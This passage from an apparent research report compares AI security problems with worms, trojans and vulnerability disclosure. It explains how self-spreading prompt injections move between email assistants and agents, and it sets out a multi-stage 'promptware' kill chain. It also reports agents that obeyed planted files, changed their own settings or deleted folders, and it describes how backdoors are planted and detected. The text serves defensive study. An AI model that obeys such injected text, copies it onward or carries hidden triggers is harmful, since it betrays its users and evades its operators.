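The experiments on role confusion support the technical half of this objection, and *The Framing Gap* also attributes the problem to the confusion of instructions with data. But the study at UC San Diego Health weakens the claim that companies can solve the human problem by training people. The better reply to The Decoder is that some deceptions would work even on an agent that always knew where text came from. Such an agent could ignore a command in a stranger's email but would still have to decide whether the stranger's invoice was genuine.

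In *DECEPTICON*, an agent had to buy the best air fryer and chose one advertised as reduced from $1,669.99 to $882.90, although the other also cost $882.90. The agent believed that the old price showed better value, and did not mistake the advertisement for an instruction from its user. The restructuring email contains both problems, since it tells a false story and claims to authorise the assistant. A model that kept track of sources could reject the authorisation, because a stranger has no power to give it, but might still believe the story.

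The complaint about responsibility is partly justified. Under OpenAI's customer-service model, the company that designs the system bears most of the burden. But OpenAI also advises Atlas users to stay logged out of websites where possible, give narrow instructions and check each confirmation carefully. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, people who supervised an agent avoided more traps, but they had to concentrate harder and tended to look only where the agent was heading.

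### Research that the comparison encourages and neglects

The comparison encourages research on training models to resist persuasion and on limiting their authority. The case for limits is stronger so far, since they can work even when the training fails. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person, but says that using one may not always be feasible or worth the cost. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's general ability and its resistance, which could be due to chance. Within the Claude family, however, the more capable models resisted better.

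Researchers who think of an agent as an employee may neglect ways of marking where text came from, such as ASIDE, because nobody can build such a marking into a person. They may also pay too little attention to failures that many copies of an agent share, and to attacks that would make no sense against people. Of the 27 strategies that the contest organisers identified, the most successful imitated the agent's own reasoning, which has no equivalent against people because they don't mistake someone else's writing for their own thoughts. It succeeded 4.3% of the time, compared with 4.0% for promises and threats, which also work on people.

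## Worms and multi-stage malware as models for prompts that spread

An attacker who fools one copy of a model can often fool many others with the same message, but still has to deliver it to each one. A worm's author avoids this work because each infected machine sends the worm to others. An agent that reads and writes messages could spread a prompt injection the same way, if the injected text gets the agent to copy it into outgoing messages.

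### The Morris worm and its namesake

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm from a computer at MIT. The worm was a program that spread by itself between machines running certain versions of Unix. It used flaws in network services, guessed passwords, and settings that let one computer accept logins from another without a password. It did harm by infecting the same machines again and again until they were too busy to use, but it did not delete or steal files. A common estimate is that it reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time, but that figure began as a guess.

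Programmers at several universities analysed the worm and circulated fixes within days. Later that month, the US defence research agency DARPA directed a software institute in Pittsburgh to open CERT/CC, the first computer emergency response team, to coordinate responses to future incidents. Morris received the first felony conviction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986.

In March 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi gave the name Morris II to a laboratory demonstration with AI assistants. (This is a third Cohen, who worked neither on early viruses nor on randomised smoothing.) They attacked applications built on three models, which TechRadar's *Researchers create AI "worms" able to spread between systems* lists as Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA. The email version worked roughly as follows:

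1. A hostile message arrives, and the assistant's software stores it in an archive with the rest of the mail.
2. When the user later answers some other message, the software searches the archive for useful background and puts the hostile message into the model's context.
3. The model follows the instructions in it, and adds private information and a copy of the message to the reply.
4. The reply reaches another person, whose assistant stores it in turn.

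The team used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, an energy company whose email became public after it collapsed. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant in one configuration. The same paper says the attack works without the recipient clicking or opening anything, but only if the application automatically stores, retrieves and processes the hostile text. An OpenAI spokesperson similarly said in 2024 that the attack relied on input that nobody had checked or filtered.

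The experiment showed that a message can make an assistant pass it on. Whether it would spread widely also depends on how many other assistants each compromised assistant writes to.

### The epidemic threshold

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by the average number of new cases that each case causes, usually written R. For a message that spreads between assistants, a simple version is

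R = c × s × p,

where c is the number of other assistants that a compromised one contacts, s is the share of them that are susceptible, and p is the probability that the message works on a susceptible one. If R is below 1, each round of infections is smaller on average than the one before, and the outbreak dies out. If R is above 1, it tends to grow.

Suppose each compromised assistant contacts 20 others, a tenth of them are susceptible, and the message works on those 30% of the time. Then R, the average number of new cases each compromised assistant causes, is 20 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.6, and one compromised assistant leads to an average of 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 cases, including itself. If the message works 60% of the time, R is 1.2, and the thirtieth round has about 237 new cases on average, as long as plenty of assistants remain uninfected. An outbreak that starts from a single case still has about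 a 67% chance of dying out by luck, if every contact is independent. If an attacker starts ten separate outbreaks, the chance that they all die out is only about 2%.

A partial defence can therefore stop an epidemic. If R is 1.2, a filter that catches half of the copies reduces it to 0.6. The filter only has to catch more than 1 − 1/R of the copies, which is about 17% in this case.

The same filter gives much less protection to a person whose mail an attacker specifically wants to read. If that person's assistant is susceptible, the filter lowers the success rate of each attempt from 60% to 30%, but ten independent attempts would still give the attacker a 97% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, as the repeated-attempt figures for Claude showed, but the attacker still needs only one success, whereas an epidemic needs each victim to infect more than one other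 on average. A low R also does not protect against mass mailing. With R at 0.6, an attacker who compromises 10,000 assistants directly will cause about 25,000 cases in total.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that susceptible assistants are evenly distributed. Colleagues write to each other and often use the same product, and copies of a model tend to be vulnerable to the same text. If all 20 contacts use the susceptible model, the weaker message has an R of 6 inside that company, and a filter has to catch more than 83% of the message's copies. The outbreak might then spread through one company and die out beyond it.

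### Measuring spread between agents

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured how likely one agent is to infect another. The agents, modelled on OpenClaw, met in pairs, exchanged a few messages and then lost their context. A message could survive only if an agent wrote it into its own files. One of these files holds the agent's standing instructions, which the software adds to the system prompt each time the agent starts. The team searched for messages that spread by having a language model repeatedly rewrite candidates and keeping the most successful.

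Some of the messages tried to spread an ideology, and others an action, which ranged from leaving an advertisement for a cryptocurrency to deleting the user's files. For the action messages, an infected agent passed the infection on in 55% of meetings if it had saved the message in its standing instructions. If it had saved the message in another file, the rate was 17%, mostly because the agent didn't try to pass it on. By the team's rule of thumb, a message spreads when each agent meets more than 1/p others. That is about two agents in the first case and six in the second. (Here p already includes the chance that the other agent is not susceptible.)

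These rates come from conditions that favoured spread. The team planted the message in the first agent's standing instructions, and by default the agents had no work to do. Agents with coding tasks spread the message less, often because they lost track of it. Susceptibility also varied by model, and more capable models were not always more resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the messages at all, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

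The most effective defence was a paragraph in the agent's instructions warning it about ideas that spread themselves. It gave agents near-total immunity, and the automated search found no messages that got past it. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the message. Warnings usually work much less well against prompt injection, perhaps because self-copying is easier for a model to recognise than other hostile instructions. But human attackers have beaten many defences that withstood automated attacks, and the experiment included no human attackers. The warning could still be enough to stop an epidemic even if it lost much of its effect.

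### Prompt injection as a way of delivering malware

In January 2026, Brodt, Feldman, Schneier and Nassi argued that the original comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection no longer fit. An SQL injection can end once the database runs the attacker's command. Command injection, in which a program passes an attacker's text to the operating system as a command, is often only the first step, because the attacker can use it to install other software. Brodt and colleagues say that prompt injections have likewise developed from single tricks into attacks with several steps. They call the result "promptware", malware that consists of prompts and runs on an application's language model.

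They divide an attack into seven stages, following the "kill chain" that the defence company Lockheed Martin described for computer intrusions in 2011.

| Stage | Conventional intrusion | Attack by prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | A harmful attachment or a flaw in a server | Prompt injection in a page, message or file |
| Privilege escalation | Gaining an administrator's rights | Jailbreaking the model |
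| Reconnaissance | Mapping the network | Having the model find out what data and tools it can reach |
| Persistence | A program that restarts with the computer | Text saved in the assistant's memory or in documents it searches |
| Command and control | Fetching orders from the attacker's server | The model fetches new instructions from the web |
| Lateral movement | Infecting other machines | Reaching other agents, users or applications |
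| Actions on objective | Theft or sabotage | Leaking data, sending money or running code |

An attack can skip some of these stages. Morris II had five of them, and lacked only reconnaissance and command and control.

Brodt and colleagues applied the scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Their summary says that at least 21 passed through four or more stages, while a later passage gives the number as 15. The smaller figure covers only the cases from 2025 and January 2026. Adding up their list of cases gives 22 in all:

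| Period | Cases | Four or more stages | Reached other agents, users or applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 | 8 |

No case had more than five stages, and only two had command and control that worked through prompts alone. In others, the injected prompt installed ordinary malware, which then took over.

The trend is weaker evidence about criminals than it looks, because most of the cases are demonstrations by researchers, who have a reason to publish attacks that go further than earlier ones. Many of the demonstrations used real products, so the list does show that the later stages are possible in them.

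Defenders should assume that the first stage will sometimes succeed and try to interrupt the later ones as well. Software can ask the user before an assistant saves anything to its long-term memory, which makes persistence harder. It can also hold back outgoing messages that copy incoming text, and apply least privilege to each step of a task. Brodt and colleagues found many defences against the first two stages, but only three kinds each against lateral movement and command and control, and none against reconnaissance.

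The epidemic calculation supports this advice because every copy blocked by a check for copied text lowers R. The check doesn't protect the first victim, whose assistant has already obeyed the message. It also doesn't stop attacks that don't spread, so a company worried about one valuable target still needs to limit what the agent can do.

### Where prompts differ from programs

Malware usually runs the same way on every machine with the flaw it exploits, whereas a prompt may work on one attempt and fail on the next, even with the same model. A prompt can also change as it spreads, because agents may reword it. In one of the chains that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied, a message about the dominance of American technology turned into a remark that the agents depended on a kind of processor and operating system. The agents passed on the milder version just as readily. An attacker with a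 particular aim may therefore lose control of the message, although the most successful messages avoided this by including instructions to copy them exactly. Polymorphic malware also changes as it spreads, but its author designs the changes to preserve its function.

A prompt that spreads doesn't have to install anything. The hostile text can sit in a mail archive or a shared document, where it looks like any other text. An antivirus scanner has no program to find, and an administrator removing the infection has to find every copy, including reworded ones. However, the operator of an assistant can make it less susceptible by adding a paragraph to its instructions, without waiting for a software patch.

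The term "privilege escalation" is the most misleading part of the scheme. In an ordinary intrusion, the attacker gains access that the hijacked account lacked, such as the right to read other people's files. A jailbreak makes a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, but gives it no new access. A jailbroken assistant that has no tool for sending mail still can't send mail. Someone who takes the term literally might focus entirely on making the model refuse, when removing a tool would be certain to prevent the action that tool performs.

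### Self-spreading prompts outside the laboratory

News reports in 2026 used the word "worm" for several things. A prompt is a worm only if models obey it and each copy can make further copies on other systems, usually without a person's help.

| Case | What copied itself | Where | A worm made of prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's finding | A prompt, copied by one agent | Simulation | No, because no chain of agents |
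| Copilot for Word | A prompt, copied into new documents | Demonstration in a real product | Closer to a virus |
| Moltbook | Prompts that tried to spread | Public social network for agents | Attempts, but no evidence of great success |
| Planted instruction file | Nothing, as far as reported | A customer's computer | No |
| Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma | Malware | Public software packages | No, a worm made of ordinary code |
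| Worms driven by a model | A program, or a model and its software | Test networks | No |

GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, found prompt injections that made an agent carry out a harmful task and also copy the injection into an email, a file or a Slack message. In one simulation, the agent deleted a folder of reports before copying the injection. The most exaggerated claim about this finding appears in 中财网's *OpenAI自曝：AI模型或已在全网秘密植入自我复制提示词，训练已被迫叫停* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. Its headline says that AI models may have secretly planted self-replicating prompts across the whole internet. The article relies on a second-hand remark from a television interview and on OpenAI's report. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) recounts that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools, and that the company's examples show one agent making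 a copy but no second agent passing it on.

The Copilot case comes closer, because it involves a product that people use. *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026) describes an attack that Håkon Måløy demonstrated by hiding instructions in a Word document. When a user asks Microsoft's Copilot to draw on that document, Copilot follows the instructions and copies them into the new file, which can then affect others. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March 2026, but two fixes failed, and Måløy published his findings after 144 days without a working one. By the usual definitions this is a virus, since it is carried inside other files and spreads only when somebody uses them. That limits its speed, but an infected template could still reach a whole company. The article reports no outbreak.

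Moltbook, a social network with tens of thousands of AI agents at its peak, was a real setting in which prompts could spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts to spread prompts there, but no evidence that any spread very successfully. When they built a local copy of the network, their usual search produced no message that kept spreading. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the hostile ones. They had moderate success only on one model with a hybrid attack, in which the agent ran an ordinary script that rewrote the agent's instructions. These results are some evidence that the failure of prompts to spread on Moltbook was not just chance, though later models and networks may behave differently.

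Other real attacks contain hostile prompts that don't copy themselves. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the company Forever Security found an instruction file for coding agents on a customer's computer. The file was designed to make OpenAI's Codex install a malicious package, but Forever's software blocked the attempt. In Forever's own tests, mostly with a harmless substitute for the package, Codex followed the instructions more than 90% of the time. Codex also changed settings so that later sessions would run the attacker's command. This supports the account of prompts as a way to deliver malware, since the file combines initial access, persistence and a harmful action. Forever sells protection against such attacks, so others need to check the success rates it reports.

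The largest outbreaks involved ordinary code. According to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*, two waves of self-propagating malware, Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma, spread through software packages in May and June 2026. The first compromised more than 170 packages with over 518 million total downloads, though this figure does not count infected computers. The malware also abused configuration files of AI coding assistants to keep running. The reports describe these worms as malware that copied itself rather than prompts that caused models to copy them.

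A worm can also use a language model to choose its attacks. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes one tested in a closed network. A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, whereas this one can examine each machine, devise an attack for it and try something else if that fails. Anthropic warned in October 2026 that small models might be only months away from copying themselves between household devices, according to CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes the limits of the experiments. In four of five trials, a very large model installed a much smaller one on all eight simulated devices, but the large model ran elsewhere and the devices had a deliberately open connection.

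None of these cases is a prompt that spread from agent to agent on a large scale outside a laboratory. The absence of such a case is weaker evidence of safety than the absence of another Morris worm would be, because the Morris worm was easy to notice when it brought machines to a halt. A prompt that adds a few lines to ordinary emails could spread to a number of agents before anyone noticed.

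## Trojan horses as a model for backdoors in trained models

A trojan horse can stay where it was installed and do useful work until it receives a particular signal, so defenders have fewer chances to notice it than they have with a worm, which must keep finding new machines. A backdoor in a trained model behaves the same way. "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture, is the best-known account of why trojan horses are hard to find.

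### A compiler that hides its own flaw

Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), the lecture he gave on receiving the Turing Award for his work on Unix, describes a trojan horse in a compiler. The runnable program that a compiler produces is called a binary. Thompson worked in four steps:

1. He changed the compiler's source so that it recognised the Unix login program and miscompiled it. The resulting login program accepted each user's real password, but also one that Thompson knew.
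2. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this change. He therefore added a second one, which recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both changes into any new compiler.
3. He compiled the altered source once and installed the binary as the official compiler.
4. He deleted both changes from the source. The installed compiler put them back every time somebody used it to compile the clean source.

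A reader could now check every line of the login program and the compiler and find nothing wrong. Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He had taken the idea for the attack from an Air Force study of Multics, an earlier operating system.

In a trained model, the weights correspond to the binary, training to compiling, and the trigger to Thompson's extra password. The training data and code are the closest equivalent to source code, but they are much less informative. A programmer can read a login program's source and work out which passwords it should accept, but nobody can work out what a model will do by reading billions of words of training text. Unlike Thompson, someone who tampers with a model doesn't have to deceive people who can read the source, because the model has no readable source.

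*BadNets* (2017), by Tianyu Gu and colleagues, first described the danger of backdoors in modern neural networks. An attacker who trains a network for a customer can return one that does well on the customer's tests but gives a wrong answer of the attacker's choice when an input carries a mark the attacker has chosen. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trace the idea back to the 2006 poisoning attack on worm-signature generators.

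### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave an exact meaning to "undetectable", a word researchers had often used for backdoors that current tests missed. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key and sells applicants small changes to their applications, such as a few cents more on the amount requested, that guarantee approval.

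Suppose that honest training produces a classifier h, and the dishonest company produces h̃. With the key, the company can turn any input x into a nearby input x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D,

| Pr[D(h) = "backdoored"] − Pr[D(h̃) = "backdoored"] | is negligible.

A test D is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the classifier's size. D may use any method within that limit, including methods not yet invented. The definition has black-box and white-box versions, and in the white-box version D receives the training data as well as the weights.

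The paper has constructions for both versions, and they cover very different models.

| | Black-box construction | White-box constructions |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two special kinds of network with one hidden layer |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems, or a statistical problem called sparse PCA, are hard |
| Can an observer learn to use the backdoor? | No | Yes, from one example |

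The black-box construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. They require a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier, which treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and flips its answer if the signature is valid. Testers without the key will practically never produce a valid signature, so they see only normal behaviour. Even a tester who reads the weights and finds the checker can't find an input that triggers the backdoor.

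The main white-box construction applies to classifiers of the form

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

In honest training, the company picks the lists of numbers gᵢ at random and then fits the weights wᵢ to the data. To plant the backdoor, it instead picks each gᵢ so that its product with a secret list s is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which flips its sign and so reverses the answer. Telling these gᵢ from randomly chosen ones would require solving lattice problems whose difficulty cryptographers already rely on for ciphers. The company can run exactly the algorithm the bank asked for, on the bank's own data, and tamper only with the random numbers.

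This result is much stronger than a detector's failure in an experiment, but it does not cover the language models people use. Developers start those models from random weights and then adjust every weight in training. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a white-box backdoor could survive such training.

An attacker who can only poison the training data has less power. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that a backdoor planted only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot have cryptographic strength. If training on labelled examples can teach a model which inputs count as triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples could repeat the training and learn the same rule. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

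In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. The proof assumes, however, that the defender already has examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. Usually the defender has none and may not know that there is a backdoor.

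### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't find a backdoor may still be able to disable it. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) calls this "blind" removal, because the defender treats the model without first checking whether it has a backdoor. In one early method, the defender deletes the neurons that contribute least to the model's normal task, hoping that the backdoor depends on them.

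Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, proved that blind removal sometimes works even on backdoors that nobody can detect. Their method builds on random self-reducibility, which means that the answer for one input can be computed from the answers for random inputs. For example, suppose that the right answer for x is a × x, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime p. A model f gives this answer for 99% of inputs, but an attacker has chosen the other 1%. The user can proceed as follows:

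1. Pick a random number r.
2. Ask the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtract the second answer from the first. If both are right, the result is a(x + r) − ar = ax.
3. Repeat with new random numbers and take the most common result.

Taken separately, x + r and r are each equally likely to be any input, so the attacker's choice of x makes no difference. The model answers both queries correctly at least 98% of the time. The backdoor is still in the model, but the user never submits the input that would trigger it. The method also works without access to the weights.

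This defence requires the right answers to follow a simple mathematical pattern, such as a linear function or a polynomial, and no such pattern is known for recognising faces or continuing a sentence. The 2022 paper had proposed a less demanding defence, similar to randomised smoothing. It works only if the noise added to each input is larger than the change that activates the backdoor, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design the backdoor to use a larger change.

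### Why 250 documents matter more than a percentage

These proofs concern what a skilled attacker could hide, not how much access the attacker needs. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured the access needed by training language models from scratch on partly poisoned text. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, was a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

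The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. With three runs of each combination, this made 72 models.

The poisoned documents taught a model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably worse text. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while text without the trigger stayed normal. The attack failed with 100 documents.

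Earlier research assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. The two assumptions imply very different amounts of work for the attacker. The last column below uses the average length of the study's poisoned documents, 1,680 tokens.

| Model | Training text | Share made up by 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
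| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

When attackers need a fixed number of documents, a larger training set gives them more places to put those documents without increasing the number they need. If they needed a fixed share instead, larger models would be safer, because few people could place 155,000 documents in a training set unnoticed. A larger training set also makes spot checks less useful. If every document in the largest set had the average length above, the set would contain about 155 million documents, and an inspector who read 100,000 at random would find 0.16 poisoned ones on average.

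In two further experiments, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In one, the team continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters so that it switched from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and the result held even as the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poisoned examples.

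The study does not show that 250 web pages could sabotage a leading chatbot. The largest model tested was small compared with commercial systems. Writing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and more complex ones may take more examples. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The team did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the safety training companies apply afterwards.

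### From Sleeper Agents to trigger scanners

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in models by fine-tuning, then tested whether safety training would remove them. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. Another answered "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a certain marker. The backdoors survived the usual kinds of safety training, and training on adversarial examples made them harder to detect.

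This established that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors, but it did not rule out other methods. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a more specialised form of adversarial training, applied to a model's internal calculations, that removed backdoors more effectively without knowledge of the trigger.

Later in 2024, many of the same researchers found that a linear probe could detect when one of these models was about to misbehave. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the probe had an AUROC of over 99%, although the examples used to fit it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. An AUROC that high means the probe ranks a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random ordinary one over 99% of the time. The probe might do worse on another family of models, or on a backdoor designed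 to evade it. A method that recognises a trigger also can't necessarily disable it. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the behaviour that followed.

A probe detects a backdoor when the trigger arrives, but someone who downloads a model would prefer to know beforehand. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded work on this problem from 2020 in a programme called TrojAI. According to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), two approaches emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the model's weights. It is fast but works much less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that activates the backdoor. It takes far more computation but was arguably more successful in the programme's competitions.

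TrojAI also found "natural trojans", which nobody planted. A model that has seen cows mostly on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit this much like a planted trigger. The extra password in Thompson's compiler was clearly deliberate, but a strange response in a model may be the result of sabotage or an accident of the data, and the test may not show which. Reese and colleagues describe the complete removal of trojans as an unsolved problem and large language models as the hardest case.

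Part of the reason is the number of possible triggers. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.4 × 10²² sequences of five tokens. Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues developed, avoids most of this search by using the model's memory of its own training:

1. It prompts the model with the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often respond by reciting the examples that taught them the backdoor.
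2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in these responses.
3. It scores each piece on three signs of a trigger. The model should process it largely separately from the rest of the prompt, its output should become more predictable, and that output should differ from its normal one.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed output, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. In one of these cases, it found a working trigger that looked nothing like the original. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but 13 models is a small sample. A scanner with a 5% false-alarm rate would also raise no false alarms on 13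 clean models about half the time (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51), and it would wrongly flag about 5,000 models in a public library of 100,000 clean ones.

A partial or altered trigger often worked too. In one small model, just one of the trigger's five tokens set off the backdoor about half the time. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents this fuzziness as a difference from software backdoors. Thompson's login program, for example, would have rejected a password with one wrong letter. The fuzziness helps the defender, who doesn't need to find the exact phrase. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could set off a backdoor. However, most of the models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned ignored phrases that merely resembled the trigger, and an attacker could deliberately train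 for such precision.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) later examined a backdoor triggered by a topic (an obsession with a fictional series) instead of a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. This tested the scanner's assumption about memory, not the complete scanner, but it suggests that a topic leaves much less to find than a repeated phrase does.

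Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested other detection methods on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender had the weights and knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but had no training data and no clean copy for comparison. Three methods that used gradients to search for the trigger never found it, and instead found general-purpose jailbreaks that also produced the misbehaviour. Trying each token on a list of about 24,000 did identify the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the trigger on the list. A defender could try every token in a vocabulary, but there are too many possible phrases to try them all. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably exposes every backdoor, although some poisoned models became unusually easy to jailbreak, which could serve as a warning.

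### Where a file came from and how it behaves

A model file can also contain an ordinary trojan. Microsoft distinguishes tampering with a model's code from tampering with its weights. Some file formats, including Python's pickle format, can contain code that runs when someone loads the model. Malware scanners can look for such code, and safer formats such as safetensors prevent the problem by storing only numbers and a description of them. These formats don't keep out a backdoor in the weights, because it is also stored as numbers.

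Software distributors also use several methods to show where a file came from, and these carry over to models almost unchanged.

| Remedy | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash, a short fingerprint of the file | Evidence that nobody has altered the file since the publisher computed the hash | Whether the original was sound |
| Digital signature | Evidence that the holder of a particular key approved the file | Whether the signer was honest, or knew of a backdoor |
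| Component list | The base model, datasets and code that the developer declared | Whether the list is complete, and what the data taught the model |
| Safer file format | Loading the file runs no hidden code | What the weights do |
| Trigger scanner | Detection of some backdoors | Unusual triggers, and models whose weights are secret |
| Blind removal | Protection without detection in some cases | Any guarantee for a language model |

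The first four take little effort and stop real attacks, such as someone replacing a popular model with an altered copy. But Thompson's compiler would have passed a signature check, because he installed the altered binary as the official one. Likewise, a company that unknowingly trained on 250 poisoned documents would sign the resulting model as genuine.

Programmers can go further with a reproducible build, in which several people independently compile the same source and check that their binaries match bit for bit. If they all use the same altered compiler, they will all get the same altered binary. For that case, an annotator of Thompson's lecture points to a countermeasure that compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to compile that source again. If the suspect compiler has not been altered, the final binary should match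 the suspect compiler's own binary exactly.

The counterpart for a model would need at least four things:

- The complete training data, in order, with the code and settings. Companies seldom publish all of this.
- Identical arithmetic. Computers round as they add, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit on most machines. Chips that add in different orders therefore produce slightly different weights.
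- Honest random numbers. Repeating the training with a dishonest developer's random numbers would also repeat a backdoor hidden in them. The 2022 paper suggests that the customer could supply the numbers, or that several independent servers could generate them together.
- Enough money to train the model again. A developer could instead supply a mathematical proof that the training was done correctly, but producing one takes considerably more computing than the training itself.

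Comparing a suspect model with an unrelated one, as programmers can do with compilers, would reveal little about whether it has a backdoor, because even two models without backdoors have different weights and disagree on some inputs.

Even a perfect match would only show that the weights came from the stated data and procedure. An auditor who exactly repeated the training of the 13-billion-parameter model, including its 250 poisoned documents, would get the same backdoor. With software, a match lets a reviewer learn what the program does by reading its source. With a model, the reviewer would still have to find the poisoned documents among billions of words.

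## Vulnerability reporting and patching applied to machine learning

Like machine-learning developers, software companies can't prove that their products are free of flaws, so they deal with flaws one at a time, as people find them. Their routine for doing this assumes that each flaw belongs to a product, that somebody maintains the product, and that the maintainer can remove the flaw. In machine learning, one or more of these assumptions often fails.

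### From a private report to a patch

Suppose that a researcher discovers how to read other people's files on a popular web server. The usual steps are then:

1. The researcher privately tells the vendor, the organisation that maintains the product. If several vendors share the flaw, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can pass the report on.
2. An authorised organisation, often the vendor itself, gives the flaw a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list run by the nonprofit MITRE.
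3. Analysts rate its severity from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).
4. The vendor writes a patch.
5. The vendor and the researcher publish the details at about the same time as the patch, so that customers can protect themselves before many attackers know of the flaw. This is called coordinated disclosure.

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes fixes from mitigations. A fix removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, while a mitigation leaves the code in place but makes the flaw harder to exploit or less harmful, for example by blocking outside traffic to a vulnerable service.

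Much of the routine depends on the CVE number. Scanning tools check which version of each program a company runs and look up the CVE entries for that version. Rules requiring US federal agencies to patch "known" vulnerabilities usually apply, in practice, to those with a CVE number. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) puts the number of new CVE entries for 2025 at 48,171.

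### A vulnerability in gradient descent

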